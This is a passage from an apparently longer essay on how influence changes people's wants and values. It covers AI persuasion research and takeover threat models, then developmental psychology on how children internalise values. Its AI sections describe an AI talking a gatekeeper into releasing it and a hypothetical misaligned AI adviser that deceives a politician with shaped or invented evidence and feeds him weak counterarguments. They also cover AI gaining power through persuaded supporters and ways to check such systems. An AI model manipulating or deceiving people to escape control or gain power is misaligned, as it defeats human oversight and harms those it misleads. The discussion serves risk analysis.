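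The political theorist Jon Elster described a similar change that can happen even without a demand. People stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster called the resulting preferences adaptive. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that for Elster this happens unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. After ten years under the system, residents might sincerely say that they never much cared who ran the water.

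This seems the most likely of these changes in a town that the system runs competently, because it requires neither fear nor affection. But the residents would only have stopped wanting something, without adopting any of the system's goals, and they might be indifferent or hostile to its plans for the next town along the river. Their loss of that desire could still be enough for a system that mainly needs people not to resist.

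It would also make residents' contentment hard to interpret. Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. Someone whose knees no longer allow her to run may come to love swimming, and nobody would call her deluded. Similarly, residents may have found that they prefer free evenings to council meetings about pipes. A survey could not easily distinguish them from residents who stopped wanting control of the pumps only because they had given up hope of getting it. A workable plan for taking back the pumps might, because the residents who had given up hope should start to want control again.

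## Whether AI influence could far exceed human influence

People already argue with, flatter and threaten one another, and most towns cope. An AI that did these things about as well as a skilled person would make a familiar problem cheaper and more common. Some researchers expect something worse, which they call superhuman persuasion: an ability to influence people clearly beyond that of the best human persuaders, across many settings. Their argument has three premises:

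1. AI systems can now influence people about as well as humans can.
2. Nothing fixes the limit of AI influence at the human level, so it could soon rise well above it.
3. An AI with far more than human influence could use it to cause a catastrophe, such as taking control from humanity, earlier than it could by most other means.

Linch set out the fullest current version of this argument in two essays for the research organisation Forethought, in October and December 2026. Linch divides human ability into three tiers: ordinary people, typical professionals doing their own jobs, and the very best, such as Zhou Enlai at diplomacy or Bill Clinton at talking politics in person. A superhuman persuader would be meaningfully better than the very best in several important ways, but would not need magic words that take over a listener's mind.

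How well the first premise holds depends on what counts as influence. AI has beaten champion debaters and professional canvassers in short text conversations, where Linch places current models between professionals and the very best humans. In October, Linch estimated that AI was between an ordinary person and a typical professional across all kinds of influence, including long relationships, mass movements and deception. This lower estimate rests mainly on an impression that AI persuasion has had little effect outside experiments. Linch expects most researchers in the field to rate AI higher.

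### From the AI box to chatbots

In 2002 some people argued that developers could keep a dangerous AI harmless by sealing it in a computer with only a text link to the outside. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the AI would talk its keeper into releasing it, and he proposed a game to test this. He played the AI, a volunteer played the gatekeeper, and they exchanged typed messages for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, but had to keep talking. Yudkowsky could promise or threaten anything within the story, but he could not offer real bribes or win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

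Both gatekeepers let the AI out. According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, Yudkowsky later played three more games for money, winning one and losing two. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game between other players that the AI side also won.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and the rules forbid both players to reveal what they said. A human played the AI, so the wins are evidence of what a human can do in two hours of typing. A cleverer system might win more reliably. But the gatekeepers were volunteers with only money at stake, so the games provide little evidence of how a guard would act if they believed that opening the box could kill people.

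In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "social manipulation" among six abilities that could help an AI take control, along with hacking and strategic planning. An AI with this ability could recruit human supporters and persuade governments to do what it wants, as well as persuade a gatekeeper to let it out.

By about 2020, some writers had begun to worry about much weaker systems, such as chatbots that promote an ideology or software that coaches a human persuader. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes tried to define what would make such a system highly competent. Barnes imagines a person talking to an AI for as long as they like, knowing that it may lie and can invent realistic videos. The AI counts as highly competent if there is an even chance that the person will trust it more than other sources for the next few days. The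 effect does not have to be permanent if the person returns for another conversation before it fades.

Barnes gave this a 15 per cent chance of becoming possible at least a year before AI could make strategic plans over long periods. Barnes gave 30 per cent each to a companion with as much sway as a charismatic partner and an assistant that people trust to filter their news, but called the numbers "very made-up". Tadepalli quotes a more confident prediction from October 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that superhuman persuasion would arrive well before superhuman general intelligence.

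### Why the best humans may not mark the limit

An AI could get far more practice at persuasion than a human can. A canvasser who held 20 conversations every working day for 40 years would have about 200,000. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI. That is as many conversations as 150 such canvassers would have in their careers, and a single system could learn from all of them.

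An AI trained on the opinions people report right after a conversation could excel at winning temporary agreement. Developers can collect those opinions immediately, but they have to wait months to find out whether a change lasts, and people don't always report what they really think. The gains in persuasiveness so far are also modest. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on past conversations made commercial models less than one point more persuasive.

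Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that an AI could have superhuman influence without manipulating anyone. The easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. An AI could search for actions that help both the person and itself. Binder compares this to a share dealer who is always ready to buy and sell, and who makes a profit on each trade while the customer also gains.

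Suppose a town's AI system needs a farmer's permission to lay a cable across his field. It could offer him a new drain he needs, paid for partly by the school next door, whose playground floods. Everyone the system approaches has a good reason to agree. Someone who knows 50 residents well can look for bargains like this among 1,225 pairs of people, while a system that has information about 10,000 residents can look among nearly 50 million pairs.

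Binder treats this as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, and expects even that bound to be well above human ability. But honest bargaining can only get people to do what benefits them, so it would not persuade residents to accept a permanent handover that left them worse off. Each good bargain might still make them depend on the system a little more.

### The problem of reach

Even a very skilled persuader can't influence people who don't listen. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments test only acceptance, because researchers pay participants to have the conversation.

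A simple sum shows how much this matters. If nobody passes the arguments on, then:

average shift in the population = share of people who talk to the AI × average shift among them

Suppose 1 per cent of the town's 10,000 residents agree to talk to the system, and it raises their ratings by 10 points out of 100. The town's average rating then rises by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 point. If ratings start at an average of 50 with an SD of 25, that is about 16 extra yes votes. Being more persuasive would not help much, because even moving all 100 of these people from 0 to 100 would raise the town's average by only one point. To shift a whole population, an AI would have to get far more people to listen, or start with people who already talk to it.

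An everyday assistant already has its users' attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested how much a company could use that attention to change users' views. In their field experiment, a chatbot covertly argued against people's views of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. They paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, and the chatbot was told to raise the policy at most once in each. A second group used the chatbot without the hidden instructions to argue. A third group also used it without those instructions, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

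The researchers chose this policy because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up easily in conversations about jobs and money. Even so, the hidden arguments had very little effect.

| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude towards the view argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point, which could be chance | 21 percentage points |
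| Typical amount of text about the policy | 54 words in a conversation that mentioned it | 212 words |
| How much more people felt that the chatbot was trying to persuade them | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

Lack of opportunity explains only part of the gap. The chatbot brought up the policy in about 3.4 per cent of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade had heard about it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's version of the chatbot. By the end, 60 per cent had heard about it. The hidden instructions raised people's chance of hearing the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on those who heard the argument because of the instructions, still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

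A passing remark therefore seems to persuade much less than a proper discussion. People whose usual subjects gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many of these conversations as other people, but their views moved no further. Some of the effect had probably worn off by the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the day before that survey, the shift was 0.099 SD. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, when it was probably largest.

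A slanted assistant changed attitudes more when people discussed the chosen subject with it at length. Before the main test, the researchers paid participants to ask the chatbot about social media. A version that favoured social media moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced one, and 0.101 standard deviations of that effect remained three weeks later. But people seldom start such conversations about politics. In the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the US midterm elections, only 0.5 per cent of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

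People who received the covert arguments were also slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it to a friend. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might lose customers, and outside auditors could notice that the chatbot had begun inserting political arguments into its answers.

The experiment is good evidence that a company can't easily change its users' politics by quietly rewriting a chatbot's instructions, but much weaker evidence about what a superhuman persuader could do. It covered one policy and one chatbot, which ran on current models with no special training in persuasion. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks before it began to argue with them. They had no close relationship with it and nothing to lose by disagreeing. The chatbot also had to be discreet with everyone, whereas an AI with its own aims could press some people openly and leave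 others alone.

### Missing effects outside experiments

If campaigns and governments can already use a better persuader than any human, there should be some sign of it, but Tadepalli looked and found almost none. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side. Republicans lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign used chatbots to converse with voters by text message. Only 1.7 per cent of the voters targeted replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied continued for an hour or more. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence efforts that used its models described five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

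The advertising figures are weaker evidence than they seem. An AI-generated advertisement is usually an ordinary one made more cheaply, and it can't answer a viewer's objections. Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and polling errors have many causes. The failed influence operations are hard to interpret because OpenAI can report only those it catches, and the most successful ones may be the hardest to catch.

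The text-message campaign is a closer match to the experiments. At that reply rate, a chatbot that moved everyone who answered by 10 points would move the average voter on its list by 0.17 points. This supports Simon's argument that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would not give it a new kind of power.

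Linch sees a similar gap in business. Industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI at about the normal rate for office work. If models were already as good as professionals at many of their tasks, these industries should have adopted them as eagerly as software engineers did.

### Resistance, luck and adaptation

Another objection is that even a very clever persuader can change people's minds only so far. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to mislead them. On his account, most propaganda and advertising has little effect, and the messages that succeed mostly tell people what they were already inclined to think.

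Barnes argues from evolution that few easy tricks should still work on a wary stranger in a short conversation, because our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost by falling for manipulation. By the same reasoning, AI should overtake people in mathematics sooner than in persuasion, since natural selection favored skill in persuasion much more strongly than skill in mathematics.

But people's defences depend on cues that an AI can supply. When a person writes 600 careful words in answer to a question, the effort suggests they care about the answer, but a language model can produce the same words without that effort. People also seem to be poor at detecting invented evidence. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, a model talked people into conspiracy theories about as easily as out of them. However, those participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, and Mercier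 would expect people with firm views to resist more.

Sceptics also point out that most famous politicians rose to power once, in circumstances that suited them, and few repeated the feat in a different setting. This suggests that their success depended largely on luck and timing, which greater skill can't replace. Persuasion also differs from chess, where the rules stay the same and a better player wins repeatedly. People learn from experience, so a trick that works at first may be widely recognised within a few months.

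*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that an AI would not have to succeed reliably. It could support many ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress. Lenin failed for years until a war created an opportunity, and an AI could also wait for one. If 100 people each had an independent 2 per cent chance of gaining power, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

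The same arithmetic can work against the AI. If each of those 100 people also had a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plan, it would have only a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of staying secret. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one success or exposure would change the odds for everyone else. However persuasive the AI was, much would depend on how closely people were watching.

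### Influence through a few people

Reach matters less when only a few people make the decision. If the council decided on the handover instead of the voters, the system would have to convince only five of the nine councillors, all of whom already read its reports. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* makes this point about the heads of AI companies, who use their own models and, according to the essay, already tend to think well of them. An AI with the support of one of them could reach the company's users and tamper with the software the company's models write for others.

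The essay's main evidence is that twentieth-century dictators, with only human abilities, gained enough power to have their subjects build whatever they ordered. An AI that was only slightly more capable than they were, and could choose whom to help, might not need the far greater abilities predicted in the second premise to gain similar power.

There are already signs that AI systems can influence people in harmful ways. The essay cites users who wrecked their lives after long conversations with chatbots. It acknowledges that they are probably more mentally ill than average, and someone in that state would be of little help to a system trying to win over a government. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) mentions a model that tried to talk an outsider into a harmful act during testing in 2026.

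One reader of the essay on slight superiority asked what an AI would do with its new power if it still needed people to run the world. Another answered that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the development of robots that could replace people, and then take over. In this scenario, persuasion gives the AI time, but the takeover depends on other abilities.

The third premise therefore depends partly on which abilities arrive first. If AI can automate AI research before it can out-persuade the best humans, it may have quicker routes to power than persuasion, which would be one tool among several. Barnes raised this possibility in 2021. In a note to the December essay, Linch says that superhuman persuasion now looks somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research than it did when most of the essay was written.

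### Advice that people have good reason to trust

Most of these objections assume that the AI has to persuade reluctant people. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) argues that people will instead have a strong incentive to believe a very capable AI, because its advice will usually be right.

Its example is a busy politician whose AI has long given excellent advice. The politician once ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI falsely claims that a longtime adviser is secretly working against the politician. A think-tank report criticises the adviser's record, and emails from constituents demand action on an issue the adviser said to ignore. The AI has shaped or invented much of this evidence. When the politician asks for counterarguments, the AI supplies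 the weakest ones it can find.

Suppose the politician starts out 50 per cent sure the accusation is true, then sees six pieces of evidence, each twice as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. If the pieces are independent, they multiply the odds by 2⁶, or 64, and the politician should be about 98 per cent sure. If five of them repeat the first, the odds only double, and the politician should be 67 per cent sure. To know which figure is right, the politician would have to find out where each piece came from, and few busy people would do that for an adviser that is almost always right.

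Limited reach and wariness offer little protection here, because the AI already has the politician's attention and anyone who checks whether it is competent will find that it is. Barnes's assistant gains trust in the same way, by being right about things people can check, so that they believe it about things they can't. A council that has seen the system correctly predict 300 burst pipes will reasonably act on its next warning, and may also believe what it says about a rival contractor. An experiment on this kind of trust would need an assistant that had given people months of valuable advice on decisions that mattered to them, which the eight-week study did not have.

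Even this kind of trust has limits. The essay on misaligned AIs predicts that an AI would succeed with claims that are surprising but believable, like the one about the adviser, but does not suggest that it could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3. As defences, the essay proposes that governments could use several AI systems with conflicting goals to check one another, and could avoid giving all copies of one system a large shared memory. But the systems might cooperate, and a politician who checked everything would work more slowly than rivals who did not.

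Leaders have always depended on advisers who might deceive them, and many have protected themselves by listening to several who disagreed. An AI adviser need not be more dangerous than a human one if the leader's other advisers can still find things out for themselves. But if a minister's five human advisers all get their information from the same AI, listening to all five does little to protect the minister from being deceived by it.

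## How children and adults take on the values of others

A minister can follow an adviser's recommendations for years without adopting the adviser's values. Psychologists who study how people take on someone else's values have mostly studied parents and children. They mainly try to explain why a child who once behaved well only because a parent was watching later does so alone.

### Explaining, threatening and being believed

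If a four-year-old boy pushes a girl off a swing, his mother could threaten to take away his bicycle, which the American psychologist Martin Hoffman called power assertion. She could refuse to speak to him, which is love withdrawal. Or she could point out that the girl is crying because he hurt her, which Hoffman called induction.

Hoffman thought induction, in which a parent explains how the child's behavior hurt someone, did most to build a lasting conscience. A child needs some pressure to pay attention, but too much makes him so frightened or angry that he learns only not to get caught. If a boy pushes a girl, induction turns his attention to her. He feels some of her distress, and feels guilty because he knows he caused it. Hoffman also suggested that after many such episodes the boy remembers that pushing hurts people but forgets who told him, so the idea seems to be his own.

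In 1967 Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein studied how parents' discipline related to conscience in children of about 12. Middle-class children whose mothers relied on induction generally showed more guilt and more consideration for others, and those whose mothers relied on power showed less. They found few such links among working-class children. The middle-class result doesn't show that discipline caused the difference, since a considerate child is easier to reason with.

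Grusec and Goodnow (1994), in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, shifted attention from the parent's method to how the child understands and responds to it. The child must first perceive the message correctly, which is easier if the parent is clear and consistent. The child must then accept it, which is more likely if the demand seems fair, if the child wants to please the parent, and if the value feels like the child's own conclusion. A raised voice might help the child perceive the message, by showing that the matter is serious, but make the child less likely to accept it. This also explains how a child can understand a parent perfectly and still disagree, or adopt a value the parent never held.

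Grazyna Kochanska, who studies conscience in very young children, argued in *Beyond Cognition* (1994) that this model suits older children and adolescents best. She wanted more attention to early emotional processes, such as how toddlers look to a parent's reactions for guidance. Grusec and Goodnow answered in *Summing-Up and Looking to the Future* that their model gives feeling as much weight as thought and applies to preschoolers too.

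Kochanska studied how willingly small children obey. In a typical session, a mother asks her toddler to tidy up some toys and not to touch some more attractive ones on a shelf. Some children tidy eagerly without reminders, which Kochanska calls committed compliance. Others drift off whenever the mother stops prompting, which she calls situational compliance. Children who show more committed compliance tend to keep to their mother's rules better when she leaves the room, but situational compliance doesn't predict this.

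Kochanska links committed compliance to a warm relationship in which parent and child respond readily to each other. A child who has come to expect hostility from a parent may resent even a mild request. Temperament also matters. In her research, fearful children who were disciplined gently tended to have a stronger conscience. Gentle discipline made little difference to fearless children, for whom a close bond with the mother mattered more.

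### From pressure to a value of one's own

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan describe internalisation as a matter of degree, on a scale from entirely external pressure to a value that fits with everything else a person cares about. Here it is applied to a girl who tells the truth.

| Stage | Why she tells the truth | When she might stop |
|---|---|---|
| External | Her parents punish lying | When they can't find out |
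| Introjected | She would feel ashamed and worthless if she lied | When she can silence the shame |
| Identified | She thinks friends need to trust one another | When she can't see how a lie would harm trust |
| Integrated | Honesty fits her other values and the person she wants to be | When another value of hers outweighs it |

"Identified" here means that she sees the value as important, which is different from Kelman's "identification".

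Introjection makes it hard to judge internalisation by whether behaviour lasts. A girl who fears shame tells the truth even when she is alone, but more because she has absorbed her parents' disapproval of lying than because she values honesty herself. Avi Assor, Guy Roth and Deci reported in 2004 that students who remembered their parents' affection as depending on good behaviour were more likely to behave as their parents had wanted, but also felt driven to do so and resented their parents.

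In 1994, Deci and colleagues tested what moves people along the scale. They gave students a dull task, watching a screen and pressing a key whenever a dot of light appeared. Some students heard a reason for doing it, some heard the experimenter admit that it was boring, and some got instructions worded as an invitation rather than an order. The researchers then left each student alone, free to carry on or stop. Students who received at least two of these kinds of support did more of the task, and those among them who did the most also tended to value it. Among students with less support, those who carried on tended to value and enjoy it less, which looks like introjection. The task was trivial and lasted only a few minutes, so the experiment is only modest evidence about how people acquire moral values.

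### The forbidden toy

If too much pressure prevents internalisation, a mild threat might do more than a severe one to change what a child wants. Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, tested this with 22 children aged about four at a Harvard preschool. An experimenter whom the children knew well showed each child five toys. He ranked the child's preferences by asking which toy the child would rather play with in each of the ten possible pairs.

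He then put the second-favourite toy on a table, told the child not to play with it, and left for ten minutes. In the mild version he said he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the severe version he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby. Every child went through both versions, about 45 days apart, in random order. Nobody played with the forbidden toy under either threat. Afterwards the child ranked the toys again.

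| | Ranked the toy higher | No change | Ranked it lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the mild threat (22 children) | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Just after the severe threat (the same 22) | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| No threat: the experimenter took the toy away with him (11) | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 45 days after a mild threat (11) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 45 days after a severe threat (11) | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Children also came to like the toy more when there was no threat, so the severe threat probably didn't make it more attractive. They liked it more either because the experimenter had drawn attention to it or because they had grown tired of the other four. The mild threat worked against this increase. But the difference after 45 days could be due to chance, and Aronson and Carlsmith thought a lasting change would take consistently mild threats over a long period.

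They explained the result by cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding two conflicting thoughts. A child who wants a toy but isn't playing with it needs a reason. A terrifying threat is reason enough, but if the threat is mild, the child can resolve the conflict by deciding that the toy isn't much fun. OpenTextBC's *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* gives a simpler explanation, called self-perception, in which people infer what they like partly by watching what they do. A child who has left a toy alone for no obvious reason may conclude, without feeling any discomfort, that he doesn't care for it.

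Ranking toys is quite different from holding a value. In *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965), Jonathan Freedman measured behaviour instead. He told primary-school boys not to play with a very attractive toy robot, using either a severe or a mild threat. Several weeks later, the boys who had resisted got another chance to play with it, and the threat no longer applied. According to Robert Cialdini's book *Influence*, 77 per cent of the boys who had heard the severe threat now played with the robot, compared with 33 per cent of those who had only been told that it was wrong.

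In 1973, Mark Lepper tested whether the severity of a threat also affected behavior unrelated to the toy. Children who had resisted temptation under a mild threat were less likely to cheat in an unrelated game about three weeks later than children who had resisted under a severe one. This is closer to how we would expect a value to affect behavior, since nobody had told the children anything about cheating.

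An early study of rewards supports this. Kelman had 12-year-olds hear a message about comic books that went against their own opinions, then write essays about it. Some were strongly encouraged to agree and promised an attractive reward for doing so, while others had much more freedom in what they wrote. The children promised the reward agreed more in their essays, but those with more freedom changed their minds more.

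### The 2024 replication

These small experiments date from a period when psychologists often published striking results that later teams could not reproduce. The most thorough check on dissonance tested a related method, in which adults write arguments for something they oppose. Researchers had long believed that people who felt free to refuse would change their attitudes more, because they couldn't blame the experimenter for what they had written. Feeling free to refuse plays the same role here as a mild threat. A well-known 1983 study of this kind found an enormous effect of 2.40 standard deviations, with ten people in each group.

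Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the method with 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most of the laboratories, two groups of students wrote in favour of higher tuition fees. One group was told that it was completely up to them whether to write, and the other was simply instructed to write. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other policies the university might consider.

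The reminder made people feel much freer to decline, at 6.50 on a nine-point scale compared with 4.44 among those told to write, but it had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Support for the policy rose by 1.00 point among those reminded of their choice, 0.97 among those told to write, and 0.47 among those who wrote about something else. Arguing for a policy therefore raised support for it by about 0.3 SD more than writing on another subject did, whether or not people felt free to refuse.

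People may have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments. Those who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, as dissonance theory predicts, but those who felt most uncomfortable ended up least favourable to the policy.

Some researchers have defended the original idea. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes a reanalysis in which people who felt freer changed their attitudes more, whichever instructions they had received. Critics of the replication also suggested that a reminder of free choice means little to people who click to accept cookies all day. In *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024), the replication team pointed out that critics came up with these explanations after seeing the results, rather than deriving them from the theory. The reanalysis is also weak evidence because people who already partly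 agreed with the policy may have felt freer about arguing for it.

The replication weakens the usual explanation for the experiments with toys, which is that people change their attitudes when they lack an outside reason for what they did. It doesn't refute the experiments themselves, because it involved no threats and no children. The claim that mild threats change children's desires now rests on a few small studies that are about 60 years old.

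### An internal substitute for the parent

A parent's influence can last only if the child retains something that keeps working once the parent has gone. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built a computer model of what this might be. Their simulated learner moves around a five-by-five grid with a few obstacles and loses 0.045 points with each step forward. Its only reward is the 0.4 points a caregiver gives it whenever it reaches a green square.

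If the square is five steps away, the trip is worth 0.4 − 5 × 0.045 = 0.175 points, so the learner goes. Once the caregiver leaves, the same trip is worth −0.225 points, so the learner does better to stay put. In the simulation, an ordinary learner quickly stopped going to the square.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the learner a second part, which used the caregiver's past rewards to predict what the caregiver would give for any action. When the caregiver was absent, the learner received this prediction as its reward. Its total reward at each step was therefore

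*U* = *R*ₑ + *P* × *R*ₛ + (1 − *P*) × *R*ᵢ

where *R*ₑ is the cost or reward from the surroundings, *R*ₛ is the caregiver's reward and *R*ᵢ is the internal one. *P* is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when the caregiver has gone. With an accurate prediction, the five-step trip is still worth 0.175 points, and the learner carried on as well as one whose caregiver had stayed.

The internal reward also let the learner improve in new situations. After training on grids with one obstacle, it practised alone on grids with five. It did better than a learner that could only repeat what it already knew, and about as well as one that still had the caregiver. This is a simple version of how people apply a value to cases nobody taught them about, where knowing that a result is good can be more useful than knowing a fixed way to get it.

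When the researchers trained the internal reward on only a twelfth of the usual data, it gave points for some movements the caregiver would never have rewarded. The learner exploited these errors by going round in loops, which raised its internal reward even though it reached the green square less often. Similarly, a child who has learned only that a clear floor earns praise might push everything under the bed.

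More feedback makes such errors rarer, but it takes the caregiver's time and delays the learner's independence. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready to leave when the benefit of one more piece of feedback would no longer outweigh the added time and delay.

In a final test, a boulder blocked another player's way to the green square, and the caregiver rewarded the learner only when that player arrived. The learner kept moving boulders out of the way after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that praising the learner as soon as it moved the boulder would be more natural, but the learner would then come to value moving boulders rather than helping. Hoffman's kind of explanation may prevent this mistake in children, because a parent who says why something matters also shows which part of it is the goal.

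The model shows that a learned internal reward would be enough to keep behaviour going, but it doesn't show that children have one. The researchers built in the switch from the caregiver's rewards to the internal ones, and their learner cannot judge the caregiver to be unfair. It can fail at Grusec and Goodnow's first step, understanding the message, but it cannot reject a message it has understood.

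### How much parents pass on

Children resemble their parents in many attitudes, but parents pass on their genes as well as their opinions. Researchers can help separate the two influences by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in some attitude than fraternal twins are, genes are a likely reason.

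In 2005 Laura Koenig and colleagues reported on the religiousness of adult male twins with an average age of 33. The correlation was 0.62 between identical twins and 0.42 between fraternal twins. A simple calculation splits the differences between people into three parts:

- genes: 2 × (0.62 − 0.42) = 0.40
- upbringing that both twins shared: 0.62 − 0.40 = 0.22
- everything else, including errors of measurement: 1 − 0.62 = 0.38

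In the researchers' fuller model, genes accounted for 44 per cent of the differences in how religious the men were as adults, and shared upbringing for 18 per cent. For how religious the men recalled being as teenagers, the figures were 12 and 56 per cent. Home apparently mattered a great deal while they lived there and much less afterwards, although part of the gap may arise because twins remember their childhood in similar ways.

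Peter Hatemi and colleagues found a similar pattern in political attitudes in 2009 by comparing twins of different ages. During adolescence, shared upbringing became more important with age, and the researchers could detect no genetic influence. Genes had a sizeable influence among people in their early twenties who had left home. A 16-year-old's political views may therefore look internalised but depend largely on living with parents who hold them. Alternatively, the teenager may have internalised those views, and university, work or new friends may have changed them later.

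Adoption studies test more directly whether parents' influence lasts, because adoptive parents pass on no genes to the child. In 2021 Emily Willoughby and colleagues studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of the seven political attitudes they measured, parents had an influence that genes could not explain. This influence was largest for general political orientation and for views on equality, while genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism. So parents can have a lasting effect on some attitudes, though much of the resemblance within families has another source.

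These percentages describe differences between people in a particular population, not how much of one person's faith came from genes. People may inherit a temperament that makes one creed more appealing than another, but they don't inherit the creed itself. The method assumes that families and friends treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the attitude. If that assumption is wrong, the calculation overstates the influence of genes. The calculation understates it when couples marry partly because they agree, because their fraternal twins then share more than half of the relevant genes.

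Parents also lose influence because adolescents accept their authority on fewer subjects. Judith Smetana has found that teenagers mostly still accept that parents may set rules about harming others or staying safe, but are much less willing to accept rules about friends, clothes or free time, which they regard as their own business. In Grusec and Goodnow's terms, they understand the message but reject it as inappropriate.

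Teenagers' wish for independence can also help adults influence them. Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and colleagues reported in 2016 that 13- and 14-year-olds chose healthier snacks after reading about how food companies manipulate young people into eating junk food than after ordinary lessons on nutrition. The reading let the teenagers see healthy eating as an act of defiance, so it appealed to a value they already held rather than giving them a new one.

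### Experts, admired people and friends

Adults already have values, so anyone trying to influence them has to work with or against those values. Kelman tested his three processes in 1954 with Black first-year college students in the United States, just before the Supreme Court ruled on segregated schools. The students heard a recorded interview in which the speaker argued that some private Black colleges should remain all Black even if the court ended segregation. One version presented the speaker as someone who controlled the college's funding, another as an attractive representative of the students' own group, and a third as a trustworthy expert. In a fourth version, the speaker had none of these advantages.

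Students gave their opinions three times. They believed the speaker would see their first answers. The second questionnaire was anonymous, but the speaker was still fresh in their minds. The third came a week or two later, in a different setting and with no reminder of the interview.

| Speaker's source of power | Speaker will see the answers | Anonymous, soon after | Later, with no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
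| Controls funding | Influence shows | It does not | It does not |
| Attractive to the students | Influence shows | Influence shows | It does not |
| Expert and trustworthy | Influence shows | Influence shows | Influence shows |

The result fits the theory well, but it covers only one opinion at one college over a short period, and the experiment did not test whether an expert could change what students valued.

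The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Francisco Gil-White proposed in 2001 that people are inclined to learn from those whom others admire. Useful skills are hard to judge directly, so a learner can save time by noticing whom other people watch and defer to. Henrich and Gil-White distinguish this prestige, which others give freely, from dominance, which rests on fear. People seek out and imitate someone with prestige, but tend to avoid someone dominant.

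In 2012, Maciej Chudek, Henrich and colleagues tested whether three- and four-year-olds prefer to copy people whom others pay attention to. The children saw bystanders watch one of two adults for ten seconds and ignore the other. The odds that a child would then copy the watched adult were more than twice the odds of copying the other. When bystanders had watched an adult use objects, children were more likely to copy how that adult used objects, but not which foods the adult chose. This is some evidence against the idea that admiration for one skill makes people copy everything about a person. Adults do, however, buy watches that tennis players recommend.

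Henrich has also argued that learners look for actions that would be a sacrifice for someone who didn't mean what they said. Listeners may agree with a preacher who praises poverty while living in a mansion, but few may choose to live in poverty themselves. People could learn values as well as skills this way, but the experiments with children tested skills and preferences. Finding out whether a child had adopted an admired adult's values would take much longer.

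Religious conversion is the clearest case of adults greatly changing their values. In the early 1960s the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark followed a small early American branch of the Unification Church, whose members outsiders later called Moonies. The group, based in the San Francisco area, expected the world to be transformed within a few years. Lofland and Stark distinguished people who only professed the beliefs from those who devoted their lives to the group, and in 1965 they published seven conditions for full conversion.

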